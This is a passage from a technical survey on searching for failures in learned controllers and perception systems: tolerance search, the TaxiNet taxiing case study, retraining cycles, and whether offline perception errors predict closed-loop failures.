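Injection measures the damage done by each error on a list. Another approach is to ask how large a deviation has to be before the system fails. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues formally defined this question in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) and developed it further in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024).

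A list of numbers, δ, describes all the deviations. For a car, δ might contain its mass, the strength of its brakes and the error of a sensor. At the nominal point, δ₀, the system behaves as its designers expect. A controller tolerates δ if every possible run of the system with those parameters has a robustness score of at least zero. The controller's tolerance is the largest set of δ for which this is true. The 2023 paper calls this set the controller's robustness, which is easy to confuse with the robustness score of a single run.

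The requirement must hold on every possible run. The systems can behave randomly, so a single run that breaks the requirement puts δ outside the tolerance, however improbable that run is. The set of tolerated deviations can have any shape, including one with holes or several separate pieces, so a controller that tolerates a 10% and a 30% increase in mass may not tolerate a 20% increase.

Computing the whole set is out of reach for a learned controller in a complex simulator. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for one informative point outside it, the violating deviation closest to nominal:

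minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0

Here Γ(δ) is the lowest score over all runs with parameters δ, and the double bars denote distance. They want the nearest violation because small deviations are more likely to occur in practice, and because any controller will fail if the deviation is large enough, so a designer learns little from such a failure.

The search may miss closer violations, so its result is only an upper limit on the deviation that the controller tolerates. A violation at distance 0.3 from nominal proves that the controller does not tolerate all deviations up to and including 0.3, but there may be another violation at 0.1. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) instead looks for the largest disturbance under which a system is guaranteed to meet its STL requirement. Where both methods apply, the true limit would lie between their results.

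### Searching in two layers

Two searches are necessary because a deviation is not yet a run. If δ contains the mass of the car and the strength of its brakes, the outcome still depends on where the car starts and what the car in front does. The algorithm separates these choices:

1. The upper layer proposes a batch of deviations.
2. For each deviation, the lower layer searches over starting states and inputs for the run with the lowest score.
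3. The upper layer rates each deviation by its score and its distance from δ₀.
4. It records the best violation so far and uses the ratings to propose the next batch.

The lower layer keeps searching after the first negative score, because the upper layer uses the lowest score found as a guide to where violations are common.

The alternative, a single search for the smallest sum of distance and score, misses violations close to nominal because they tend to be narrow, with scores just below zero. Suppose that one deviation is 0.2 from nominal and its worst run scores −0.1, while another is 0.5 from nominal and its worst run scores −2. The sums are +0.1 and −1.5, so the search returns the more distant violation.

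For the upper layer, Zhang and colleagues mainly use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Like cross-entropy sampling with a bell curve, CMA-ES draws a batch of points, keeps the best ones and moves the curve towards them, but it reshapes the curve differently. Suppose there is one parameter, the curve is centred on 0, and the best two points are at 2 and 3. Both methods can move the centre to 2.5. Cross-entropy sampling then measures the points' spread around the new centre, which is 0.5, so the next batch stays close to 2.5. CMA-ES measures the spread around the old centre, which is about 2.5, so its curve stretches in the direction in which the results were improving. It blends this new spread with the curve's previous shape. It also takes longer steps when successive moves point the same way and shorter ones when they cancel out.

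The 2024 paper adds a heuristic for cases in which the scores give little guidance. It compares the worst run under a deviation with the worst run under nominal conditions by writing each as one long list of numbers, Tr, and computing the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (Tr_δ · Tr_δ₀) / (‖Tr_δ‖ ‖Tr_δ₀‖)

A value near 1 means that the two runs are nearly proportional. The idea is that a controller trained by trial and error adapts closely to its training simulator, so a run that is unlike the nominal one is a sign that the controller is starting to perform poorly.

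Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated car that has to drive between two boundaries. Two parameters multiply the car's steering and speed commands, and their nominal values are 20 and 0.5.

| Deviation (steering, speed) | Distance from nominal | Lowest score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.566, 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 |
| 15.136, 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 |

The distances and scores hardly differ, but the similarities do, so the heuristic directs the search towards the upper row. This is a reasonable guess, but a different run is not necessarily worse. Cosine similarity also ignores magnitude, so if the list contained only the car's sideways position, a car that swerved twice as far at every step would have a similarity of exactly 1.

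### What the benchmark found

The 2023 benchmark has eight simulated systems, and the paper compares controllers designed by classical methods with controllers trained by reinforcement learning (RL), that is, by trial and error. In the main experiment, each search could try 100 deviations per run, and the researchers repeated it three times. These are some of the results with two varying parameters:

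| System and controller | Violations in three runs, random search | Violations in three runs, CMA-ES | Nearest violation, random / CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, model-predictive | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 1 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| Cruise control, RL | 23, 17, 15 | 8, 6, 29 | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| Cart-pole, classical | 11, 12, 4 | 3, 4, 10 | 0.38 / 0.42 |
| Water tank, classical | 37, 33, 38 | 17, 24, 20 | 0.12 / 0.06 |
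| Water tank, RL | 24, 29, 37 | 9, 15, 21 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Fuel control, either type | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none |

For cruise control, the requirement is a safe distance from the car in front, and the possible deviations are the mass of the following car and how hard the leading car accelerates and brakes. A model-predictive controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the car and carries out the first part of each plan. This controller violated the requirement only far from the nominal point, at distances between 0.64 and 0.71. These distances seem to use a scale on which the full search range of each parameter is 1. If the nominal point is in the middle of the search range, the corners are 0.71 away, so all the violations are close to a corner.

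CMA-ES found five violations of this controller in 300 samples and random search found one, which is weak evidence in favour of CMA-ES. On most of the other systems, CMA-ES found fewer violations than random search because it concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe, but those it found were usually closer to nominal. The classical cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, is an exception. Its score is flat across most of the safe region and then drops abruptly, so it gives CMA-ES little guidance. With four parameters instead of two, CMA-ES found 0, 8 and 48 violations of this controller in its three runs, which vary too much to give a stable average.

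Zhang and colleagues observe that the classical controllers often have larger safe regions than the learned ones and that their scores fall more smoothly. The cruise-control results fit this pattern, but the water-tank results don't, because the classical controller there has violations much closer to nominal.

The fuel-control system is the only one in the benchmark whose deviations are sensor errors, which are error factors in the measurements of the air flow and the air-fuel ratio. Neither search found a violation for either controller in a total of 1,200 samples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system is safe throughout the range of errors specified by Toyota, which published the model. The benchmark also included a lane-keeping system, but it needed too much computing to run.

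In 2024 they compared the two-layer search with a single search on six systems, all with learned controllers. Each method had 10,000 simulations per run, which the two-layer search divided into 100 deviations with 100 simulations each. These are the distances of the nearest violations in three runs:

| System | Single search | Two layers, CMA-ES | Two layers, with cosine heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
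| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between two boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search with plain CMA-ES did better than the single search wherever the two could be compared, although the difference was negligible on the water tank. The heuristic helped on four systems but worsened the results on cruise control and the water tank. The case for two layers is therefore fairly good, while the heuristic seems worth trying alongside plain CMA-ES.

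These simulations are fast because none of them has to render images for a network. A run in CARLA can take a minute or more, and at that rate 10,000 runs in sequence would take about a week.

### Is this more general than VerifAI?

Zhang and colleagues call their notion of deviation "more general" than VerifAI's. They say that VerifAI varies environmental parameters such as brightness, which affect a machine-learning perception model, whereas their deviation δ can include any external or internal change or sensor error.

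The description of VerifAI is too narrow, because Dreossi and colleagues allow the abstract feature space to include parameters of controllers and machine-learning components as well as the environment. In one of their 2019 tests, they varied the mass and length of the pole in a cart-pole system, along with its starting position and angle, and the learned controller failed in 38 of 1,000 samples. Varying the mass and length changes f, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues add a definition of tolerance and a method that searches for the nearest violation, but neither requires a wider range of parameters than VerifAI has.

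Their definition is still broad enough to include perception. One can treat the camera, renderer and network as part of the simulated system and add fog density and time of day to δ, alongside the mass. A search over δ then includes the searches over e described earlier.

The sensor errors in the benchmark are much simpler than this. A fixed measurement error cannot represent a perception error that varies with the state and the weather. Suppose the braking car's controller starts to brake when the reported distance equals the stopping distance plus 15 metres, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s and 21.25 metres at 10 m/s. In fog, the network first detects the obstacle at 22 metres and reports the distance correctly from then on. A tester imitates the fog by adding a constant 18 metres to the reported distance, which also makes the car start braking at 22 metres when it travels at 20 m/s.

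| Speed | Score in clear air | Score in fog | Score with constant offset of 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | +15 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 m/s | +15 | +15 | −3 |

At 20 m/s, the sensor offset reproduces the effect of the fog exactly. At 10 m/s, the car in fog detects the obstacle just in time to brake as usual, but the car with the offset starts to brake only 3.25 metres from the obstacle and crashes. An engineer who relied on the offset would try to fix a low-speed crash that the fog doesn't cause.

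A more elaborate formula, in which the size of the error depends on speed, distance and fog density, could match both rows, and δ could contain its coefficients. But finding the form of that formula requires running the network on images in fog. The experiments show that the method can find small changes in mass, force or flow that cause failures, but none of the benchmark systems has image-based perception, so how well the method would find such changes in weather is untested.

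### Rain changes two things at once

Rain can obscure the camera's view and make the road slippery, so it affects the loop through both h and f. In the braking example, the car travels at 20 m/s, with a nominal detection distance of 40 metres and braking of 8 m/s². Suppose heavy rain reduces the network's detection distance to 30 metres and the wet road reduces braking to 6 m/s². The weaker braking lengthens the stopping distance from 25 to 33.3 metres.

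| Case | Detection distance | Braking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 40 m | 8 m/s² | +15 |
| Rain affects only perception | 30 m | 8 m/s² | +5 |
| Rain affects only braking | 40 m | 6 m/s² | +6.7 |
| Rain affects both | 30 m | 6 m/s² | −3.3 |

Testing perception in the rain on a simulated dry road finds no failure, and neither does testing the brakes on a wet road with perfect perception. When rain affects both perception and braking, the car hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 3.3), or about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

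The two teams could have predicted this from their scores, but not from two verdicts of "safe". Late detection uses up 10 metres of the 15-metre margin and weak braking uses up 8.3, so together they exceed it. The losses can simply be added only because the score in this example is one distance minus another. In a system that switches between modes, like the emergency braking controller in the earlier study, the combined effect could be much larger or smaller than the sum. The score also depends on the car's behaviour. If the car slows to 17 m/s in the rain, the stopping distance falls to 24.1 metres and the score in the last row rises to +5.9.

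Common test methods separate the effect on sensor readings from the effect on dynamics. In CARLA 0.9.11, for example, the weather settings leave the physics unchanged, so a tester who increases the rain is testing the case in the second row of the table unless they also change the vehicle model.

*Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), by the American motoring association AAA, reports a test with the same limitation on four real cars. Researchers sprayed water onto the windscreen while each car approached a stationary dummy vehicle. The cars hit the dummy in 17% of the runs at 25 mph and in 33% at 35 mph. There were no collisions when the researchers instead dirtied the windscreen with a mixture that included insects. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International notes that the spray did not reach the road or the tyres, so the collisions are evidence that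 water in front of a camera can cause automatic braking to fail on a dry road. If the road had also been wet, the cars would have needed more distance to stop and would probably have collided more often. The test also left out rain in the air between the car and the dummy, because the spray came from a nozzle just above the glass.

### What distance means across brightness, rain and mass

If δ contains rain, brightness and mass, finding the nearest violation requires comparing changes in different parameters. Rain in millimetres and mass in kilograms cannot be compared directly, so the usual solution is to divide each change by the width of that parameter's search range. The choice of range then affects which violation counts as the nearest.

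The braking car shows this with two parameters. At 20 m/s it fails whenever the detection distance multiplied by the braking rate is less than 200. If the search covers detection distances from 0 to 40 metres and braking from 0 to 8 m/s², the nearest violation is just below 31.6 metres and 6.3 m/s², a moderate loss of both. If the engineer then decides that braking below 4 m/s² is unrealistic and narrows that range to 4 to 8, a given change in braking counts twice as much, and the nearest violation moves to about 26.6 metres and 7.5 m/s². The engineer would have reason to improve both the camera and the tyres after the first result, but mostly the camera after the second, although the car is the same.

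Zhang and colleagues point out another problem with their own measure. In the cart-pole system, increasing both the mass of the cart and the force that pushes it can leave the motion almost unchanged, even though the distance between the two settings is large. The same happens with the braking car if its deceleration is modeled as force divided by mass. Raising both by 50% leaves the deceleration at 8 m/s² and the score at +15, while raising the mass by 30% and lowering the force by 20% reduces the deceleration to 4.9 m/s² and the score to −0.6. Measured in proportional changes, the harmless deviation is about twice as far from nominal as the one that causes a crash.

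They suggest the Wasserstein distance as a possible replacement. It measures the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. If mass and force both rose by 50%, the distribution of the car's position one step later would not change, so the distance would be zero. For weather, however, the comparison has to include perception. Fog does not change how the car responds to a given brake command, so comparing only f with and without fog would give a distance of zero even for fog that causes a crash.

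The argument that smaller deviations are more likely is also weaker for the environment. It is plausible for mass or brake strength, which manufacturers keep close to a design value. But if the nominal condition is noon under a clear sky, midnight is the largest possible deviation in time of day, even though it occurs every day. For weather, the "nominal" condition is often the one in which engineers prefer to test. Categories such as cloud type have no natural distance between them. When data on real conditions exist, an engineer can search for the most probable failure instead of the nearest, as adaptive stress testing does for rain on lidar. Without such data, it is safer to report the failure boundary where possible. For the braking car, the boundary is given by the rule that detection distance times braking must be at least 200. Readers can apply this rule to the rain they expect without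 deciding how many metres of visibility are equivalent to one m/s² of braking.

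## Finding and repairing the causes of failure in an aircraft taxiing system

After a search, an engineer still has to work out why the system failed and how to change it. Fremont and colleagues went through this whole cycle once with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway.

### The aircraft and its requirement

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

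Boeing gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without telling them which images it was trained on, so they did not know in advance where its gaps might be. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated every experiment. The figures below come from the repeated experiments.

The Scenic program for the six-parameter search placed the aircraft up to 8 metres either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30° off course, at a simulated time between 6 am and 6 pm. The controller then steered for 30 seconds in X-Plane.

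Boeing required the aircraft to always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. An aircraft that starts 8 metres away violates this immediately, so for these runs the team required it only to come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and then stay there until the end. In the notation of the first section, this is "eventually[0,10] always (1.5 − |cross-track error| ≥ 0)".

The score for this formula is simpler than it looks. The later the "always" part begins, the fewer values its minimum covers, so the best starting moment in the first 10 seconds is the last one:

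score = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline between seconds 10 and 30)

An aircraft that reaches the centreline quickly but drifts 4 metres away at second 20 therefore scores −2.5.

In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway entirely 9.1% of the time. Failures were common enough that random sampling alone could find them.

### Reading the table of results

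VerifAI can analyse its results table automatically, but because there were only six parameters, the team could plot the score against each one and look for patterns.

Nearly all runs in the late morning met the requirement, but early-morning runs consistently failed. Fremont and colleagues attributed these failures to dim light.

Position along the runway made little difference except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the score fell to around −30, so the aircraft was more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres. In the simulated images, the crossing obscures both the centreline and the edge markings.

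The effect of cloud depended on the hour. The aircraft did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky at 8 am, but much better under the cloud at 2 pm. A plot of cloud type alone would have averaged these two effects. The poor results on clear afternoons were surprising, because the images are bright and the network does very well at noon, when the light is brightest. When the team compared images from different hours, they saw that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under cloud.

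Plots get harder to read as the number of parameters grows. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested a car detector on composite road images with 14 parameters and analyzed the failures with statistics instead. For categorical parameters, such as car model or road type, they counted which combinations appeared most often among the failures. Of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing toward it. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

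This is weak evidence, because their table contains only failures. If the same combination also makes up 13 of every 500 images that the detector handles correctly, it is unrelated to the failures. The TaxiNet table includes successful runs, so it allows this comparison.

For numerical parameters, Dreossi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the counterexamples vary most. They first explain that a parameter with a large weight in that direction hardly matters, since the detector fails whatever its value. They then contradict this by concluding from large weights for brightness and contrast that the detector is sensitive to both. The first interpretation makes more sense, because if failures occur at every level of brightness, changing the brightness will not prevent them.

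### Switching off the shadows

The shadow was only a hypothesized cause, because clear afternoons differ from cloudy ones in other ways too. To test it, Fremont and colleagues fixed the aircraft's starting position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day. They ran this series once with shadows and once with shadows disabled in X-Plane. With shadows, the score fluctuated strongly during the afternoon as the shadow moved across the image. These fluctuations disappeared when shadows were disabled.

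Since nothing else changed between the two series, this is good evidence that shadows caused the afternoon failures. But the test removed all shadows, so attributing the failures to the aircraft's own shadow also relies on what the team saw in the images. The test would be impossible at a real airport, where nobody can remove shadows without changing the sunlight.

The other two explanations were not tested this way. The intersection explanation is hard to doubt because the failures match the intersection's location so closely. Dim light is also a plausible cause, but the morning sun changes the colours in the image as well as the brightness. A test that varied only brightness could separate the two effects.

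### Replacing the network with the truth

The other test was meant to find which part of the system was at fault. The team reran the counterexamples but gave the controller the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement.

This proves that the controller can handle all of these starting conditions if its estimates are correct, so each failure required a wrong estimate. In terms of compositional falsification, all the counterexamples belong to U⁺, the conditions that are safe with perfect perception. The team could therefore expect a better network to help. But changing the network may not be the only possible repair. For example, a controller that averaged the estimates over several frames might not have reacted to a brief error.

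The result is easy to interpret because TaxiNet has only two main parts. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried similar replacements in Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. They attributed a failure to a module only if no other module made an error around that time. When they replaced perception's output with the ground truth, 89.2% of the failures attributed to perception disappeared. They explain that the rest remained because the later modules can still make unsafe decisions from correct information.

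For planning and control, there is no single true plan to substitute, so the experiment used immediate braking instead. The figure was 100%, but immediate braking would prevent many collisions whatever their cause. Also, of the 265 failures that an existing search tool found in Pylot, 190 did not meet the condition that exactly one module was in error.

A mistake in perception also makes the prediction and the plan look wrong, which makes the cause hard to locate. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether each module's output makes sense given its inputs. If perception fails to report a pedestrian and the planner drives into them, the planner's output is still consistent with its inputs, so the search for the cause moves back to perception.

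### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues first retrained the network without using the counterexamples. They drew new conditions from the Scenic program they had used in the search, rendered one image for each, and trained on the same number of images as before, with the same settings. In a variant, they chose the conditions with Halton sampling.

Both networks handled all hours and cloud types about equally well but still failed at the intersection. The team then changed the program so that half of the training images, up from a fifth, came from 1,200 to 1,600 metres. They also increased the share from the first 400 metres, where performance was also weak.

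| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random set | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set with Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set emphasising the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the new random set, so covering the conditions more widely helped more than concentrating on known failures. If each figure comes from about 4,000 runs, the success rates have a margin of error of a little over one percentage point, so 82% and 83% are practically the same. The drop in runs leaving the runway, from 3.9% to 0.6%, is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. However, each row describes a single trained network, and retraining from a different random start might give somewhat different figures.

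With the last training set, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, although it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The network trained on this set also did worse on the rest of the runway than the other two retrained networks. The number of images was fixed, so more images of the intersection meant fewer of everywhere else. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a failure rate of 14% is far too high for a safety-critical system, and they describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that was never meant for deployment.

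### Do images of failures help more than other images?

The team wrote the emphasis on the intersection by hand, but they also showed that a search can find it. Starting from the original program, they applied cross-entropy sampling to the randomly retrained network for about 1,200 runs. The sampler finally placed about 79% of its probability on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% on 1,200 to 1,400 metres and 5% on the first 200 metres. The plots showed the worst performance in these places, and the sampler found them without an airport map.

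Further training on such images was less successful. The team took the randomly retrained network, which had a success rate of 82%, added 20% more images to its training set and trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the data). The success rate rose to 85% with extra images from the original program, stayed at 82% with images from the learned failure distribution, and fell to 73% with images of the intersection only, taken between 1,350 and 1,550 metres.

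Training on too many intersections does not explain the drop. The original program spreads its images evenly over 2,000 metres, so 10% of them come from that 200-metre stretch. Adding another 20% from the same stretch raises its share to (10 + 20)/120, or 25%. The stretch has the same share in the hand-written training set that achieved 86%, because it covers half of a range that supplies half of the images. The drop may instead come from continuing to train an existing network rather than starting again, or from chance.

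The 2018 study by Dreossi and colleagues had been more encouraging. They trained a detector called squeezeDet on 1,500 composite images, and it reached about 98% precision (the share of its detections that are real cars) and 98% recall (the share of real cars that it detects) on ordinary test images. They then generated images that it got wrong, added 750 of them to the training set and used others for testing. On a mixed set of these difficult test images, the results were:

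| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 76% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing images | 70% | 81% |
| Counterexamples found with Halton sampling | 80% | 88% |

In the 2018 study, counterexamples clearly helped more than altered copies. But the study did not test adding 750 new images from the same generator regardless of whether the detector got them wrong. The TaxiNet experiment did include such images, and they did better than the images of failures. The 2018 study also tested only the detector, without a controller or a moving car, so it cannot show whether the retrained detector would prevent any collisions.

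### The same cycle with newer models

Many recent driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a planned path. Such a model has no separate distance estimate that an engineer could replace with the true distance, so the engineer has to diagnose a failure from the model's behaviour.

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated search and retraining five times with vision-language-action models. They reconstructed real streets from recorded drives and inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. The difficulty depended on how many seconds remained before a collision when the pedestrian became visible. After each round, they measured the failure rate at four levels of difficulty and divided the next batch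 of training scenes among the levels in proportion to those rates. If the failure rates were 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the hardest level would get 60/130, or 46%, of the new scenes.

For the model ReCogDrive, the share of planned paths that avoided the pedestrian rose from 39.0% to 76.5% on test scenes not used in training. With equal amounts of training, updating the failure rates after every round gave 75.1%, keeping the first round's rates gave 72.3%, and ignoring failure rates gave about 69%. Concentrating on failures produced a moderate gain here, whereas it did not help in the further training of TaxiNet.

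Luo and colleagues also found that retraining can appear to work when it does not. They normally paired each training scene with an otherwise identical one without a pedestrian. When they left out the scenes without pedestrians, the share of collision-free paths rose to 94.4%, but the model had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there, and its progress on empty streets fell by two thirds.

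The other problem appeared when the models controlled the simulated car. After retraining, another model, AutoVLA, improved from 26.1% to 57.9% when it planned paths from images along a fixed route. But when it controlled the car, its rate of collisions with the pedestrian rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. An engineer who had checked only the planned paths would have replaced the original model with a much more dangerous one. Two further rounds of training on closed-loop runs reduced the collision rate to 12.3%.

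In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) also automate the diagnosis. They argue that two collisions can have the same score but different causes, such as noticing a car too late and steering erratically. Their method records which parts of the image influenced the driving model, how uncertain its commands were and how much they changed from frame to frame. A vision-language model writes a diagnosis from this evidence, and a language model designs new training scenes based on it. The diagnosis is still a hypothesis, as the shadow explanation was before anyone switched the shadow off, so it would be worth testing by changing only the suspected cause.

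### When to search again

Fremont and colleagues completed only one round of search, diagnosis and retraining. In *AeroRSI*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a new search is necessary after each round. They trained a model that flies a simulated drone from camera images and written instructions. When a flight failed, they returned to a moment before the failure, tried other actions and kept those from which the model could fly on safely. They then trained the model on these repairs. Three rounds raised the success rate on test routes from 46.4% to 67.5% and cut collisions by half.

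To find out what the second round contributed, they compared it with training that used only failures of the original model:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One round of search and repair | 57.6% |
| One round, then more training on the same repairs | 60.3% |
| Twice as many failures of the original model, with one longer training | 63.0% |
| Two rounds, with a new search after the first | 66.0% |

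At least 87% of the old repairs still worked when later models flew on from them, but the failures now happened in different places. On routes where the models before and after the first round both failed, their failures were a median of 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when the same model flew a route twice. One reason is that a flight ends at its first failure, so a drone that hits a tree never reaches the building behind it. The type of failure also changed, with flights that ran out of time increasing from 1.2% to 6.8% over the three rounds.

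Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found something similar with a later, public version of TaxiNet. They calculated which starting positions would lead the aircraft to leave the runway, then added images from those positions to the training data. Retraining shrank the set of unsafe starting positions by 20%. At a second airport, however, some starting positions became worse, and the aircraft still failed where another runway merged from the right, a situation missing from the added images. They conclude that the process must be repeated, because retraining can introduce new failures.

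Any change to the network's weights requires a new search, because it can alter the output for any image. A condition that was safe may no longer be safe after retraining, even if the new training images are unrelated to it. For TaxiNet, repeating 4,000 runs of 30 seconds takes about 33 hours if the simulator runs in real time, and running several simulators in parallel can shorten this.

Repeating only the old counterexamples takes less time and is still a useful check, particularly with variations, but it cannot reveal new failures. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes how to turn one failure into a family of related tests that engineers can rerun after each update, as a supplement to the original search. If the simulation involves chance, engineers should run each test more than once. When Wu and colleagues evaluated the same drone model twice, the outcome changed on about a quarter of the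 routes. If a condition caused a failure half the time before the repair, one successful rerun is weak evidence that the repair worked, but five successes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the repair had changed nothing.

Other changes need less work. If only the requirement changes, engineers can calculate new scores from the stored paths without new simulations. If they extend the permitted hours into the night without changing the system, they need to search only the night hours. A new controller requires new closed-loop runs because the aircraft will reach different positions, but the network's measured errors on the old images remain valid.

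Researchers are also trying to keep some of the earlier evidence after retraining. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls for methods that identify which evidence an update affects, so that engineers don't have to either reuse all of it or repeat every test. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a statistical method that combines driving records from before and after a change, under cautious assumptions, to reduce the amount of new driving needed. For a prototype like TaxiNet, it is simpler to run the whole search again, since that takes only a day or two of simulation.

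## Whether perception errors predict system failures

Repeating the whole search after every change suits a prototype such as TaxiNet, but when the simulator is slower and updates are frequent, engineers would rather test the network alone. This offline testing adds artificial rain, fog or glare to recorded images and measures how much worse the network's output gets, whereas online testing runs the network inside a moving vehicle, simulated or real. Offline tests can replace online ones only if the conditions that cause large errors are also the ones in which the vehicle breaks its requirement. One reason to doubt this is that some misclassifications in the emergency braking study were harmless.

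### How the loop absorbs an error or makes it grow

Suppose a network reports how far a car is from the centre of its lane, and in every frame the controller removes a tenth of the reported distance. If y is the true distance and d is the network's error, the distance one frame later is

y(t+1) = y(t) − 0.1 × (y(t) + d(t))

The car starts in the centre and drives for 50 frames:

| Error during the run | Average error | Largest distance from the centre |
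|---|---|---|
| 1 m, switching sides every frame | 1 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 m to one side for 5 frames, then none | 0.1 m | 0.41 m |
| 1 m to one side for 10 frames, then none | 0.2 m | 0.65 m |
| 1 m to one side throughout | 1 m | 0.99 m |

The average error in the first row is ten times that in the second, but it moves the car only a quarter as far because each wrong correction largely cancels the one before. If the car has half a metre of room on each side, the ten-frame error takes it out of its lane but the five-frame error does not. The car's position when the error begins also matters. If the car is already 0.3 metres off centre in the direction of the push, the five-frame error moves it to 0.59 metres, which is outside its lane.

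The braking car from the first section needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s and normally detects the obstacle at 40 metres. At ten frames per second, it covers 2 metres per frame. If the network misses the obstacle for seven consecutive frames from that point, the car starts braking at 26 metres and stops 1 metre before the obstacle. An eighth miss causes a collision. At 10 m/s, eight misses still leave the car 32 metres away, and it needs only 6.25 metres to stop.

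The lane equation treats the error as independent of the car's position, but in a real loop a wrong command moves the car and so changes the next image. A network whose training images all came from the middle of the lane may misjudge the view from the edge. If it outputs "centred" wherever the car is, the car never steers back to the middle.

### Earlier comparisons of offline and online tests

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found evidence of this effect in 45 networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. They compared each network's mean squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed. With a forward camera on a car that an automated expert drove well, the correlation was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.54 with recordings in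 which they had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when they included two cameras facing 30 degrees to either side. Both changes add views from a car that has gone off course. All three correlations cover only the better half of the networks, which probably lowers them.

Two of the networks had similar errors on recorded images, but one completed most trips while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

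In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the offline and online test results of three steering networks in each of 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads and weather. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two results disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the network.

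In Ul Haq and colleagues' combined results for all three networks, 74 of the 76 cases with a large offline error also failed online, but so did 150 of the 194 cases with a small one. A tester who simulated only the cases with large errors would have missed two thirds of the failures. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for road and weather conditions in which offline results reliably matched online ones, but found no rule that predicted agreement more than 71% of the time. The networks drove poorly in this simulator, failing in 83% of all cases, so the proportions could be quite different for a better system.

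Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that averaging the error over a whole run hid failures, because a minute of good driving can mask the few bad seconds before a car leaves the road. They repeated the comparison with a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and with a simulated copy of it, adding noise, blur and weather to the images. In simulation, they missed 20 of 36 failures when they averaged the error over the whole run, but only two when they used just the three seconds before the car left the track. With the three-second window, the offline and online verdicts agreed in 83% to 100% of cases overall.

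The same three researchers had taken a different view in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which called testing the network alone "ineffective in production". The newer result is good evidence that individual frames contain large errors shortly before a failure. It is less useful for prediction, because nobody knows which three seconds to examine until the car has failed. The drift may also have caused some of those errors, since the camera was by then recording unusual views.

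### 72 perturbations in a full-size car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, took the comparison to a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They collected 41 artificial changes to camera images and 31 to lidar scans, which they call perturbations. Some imitate weather, and others imitate sensor noise, blur or missing data. Most come in several strengths. The tests had three stages:

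1. On recorded data, they applied each perturbation to a 128-second drive with 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans, and compared the output with the output for the unaltered recording.
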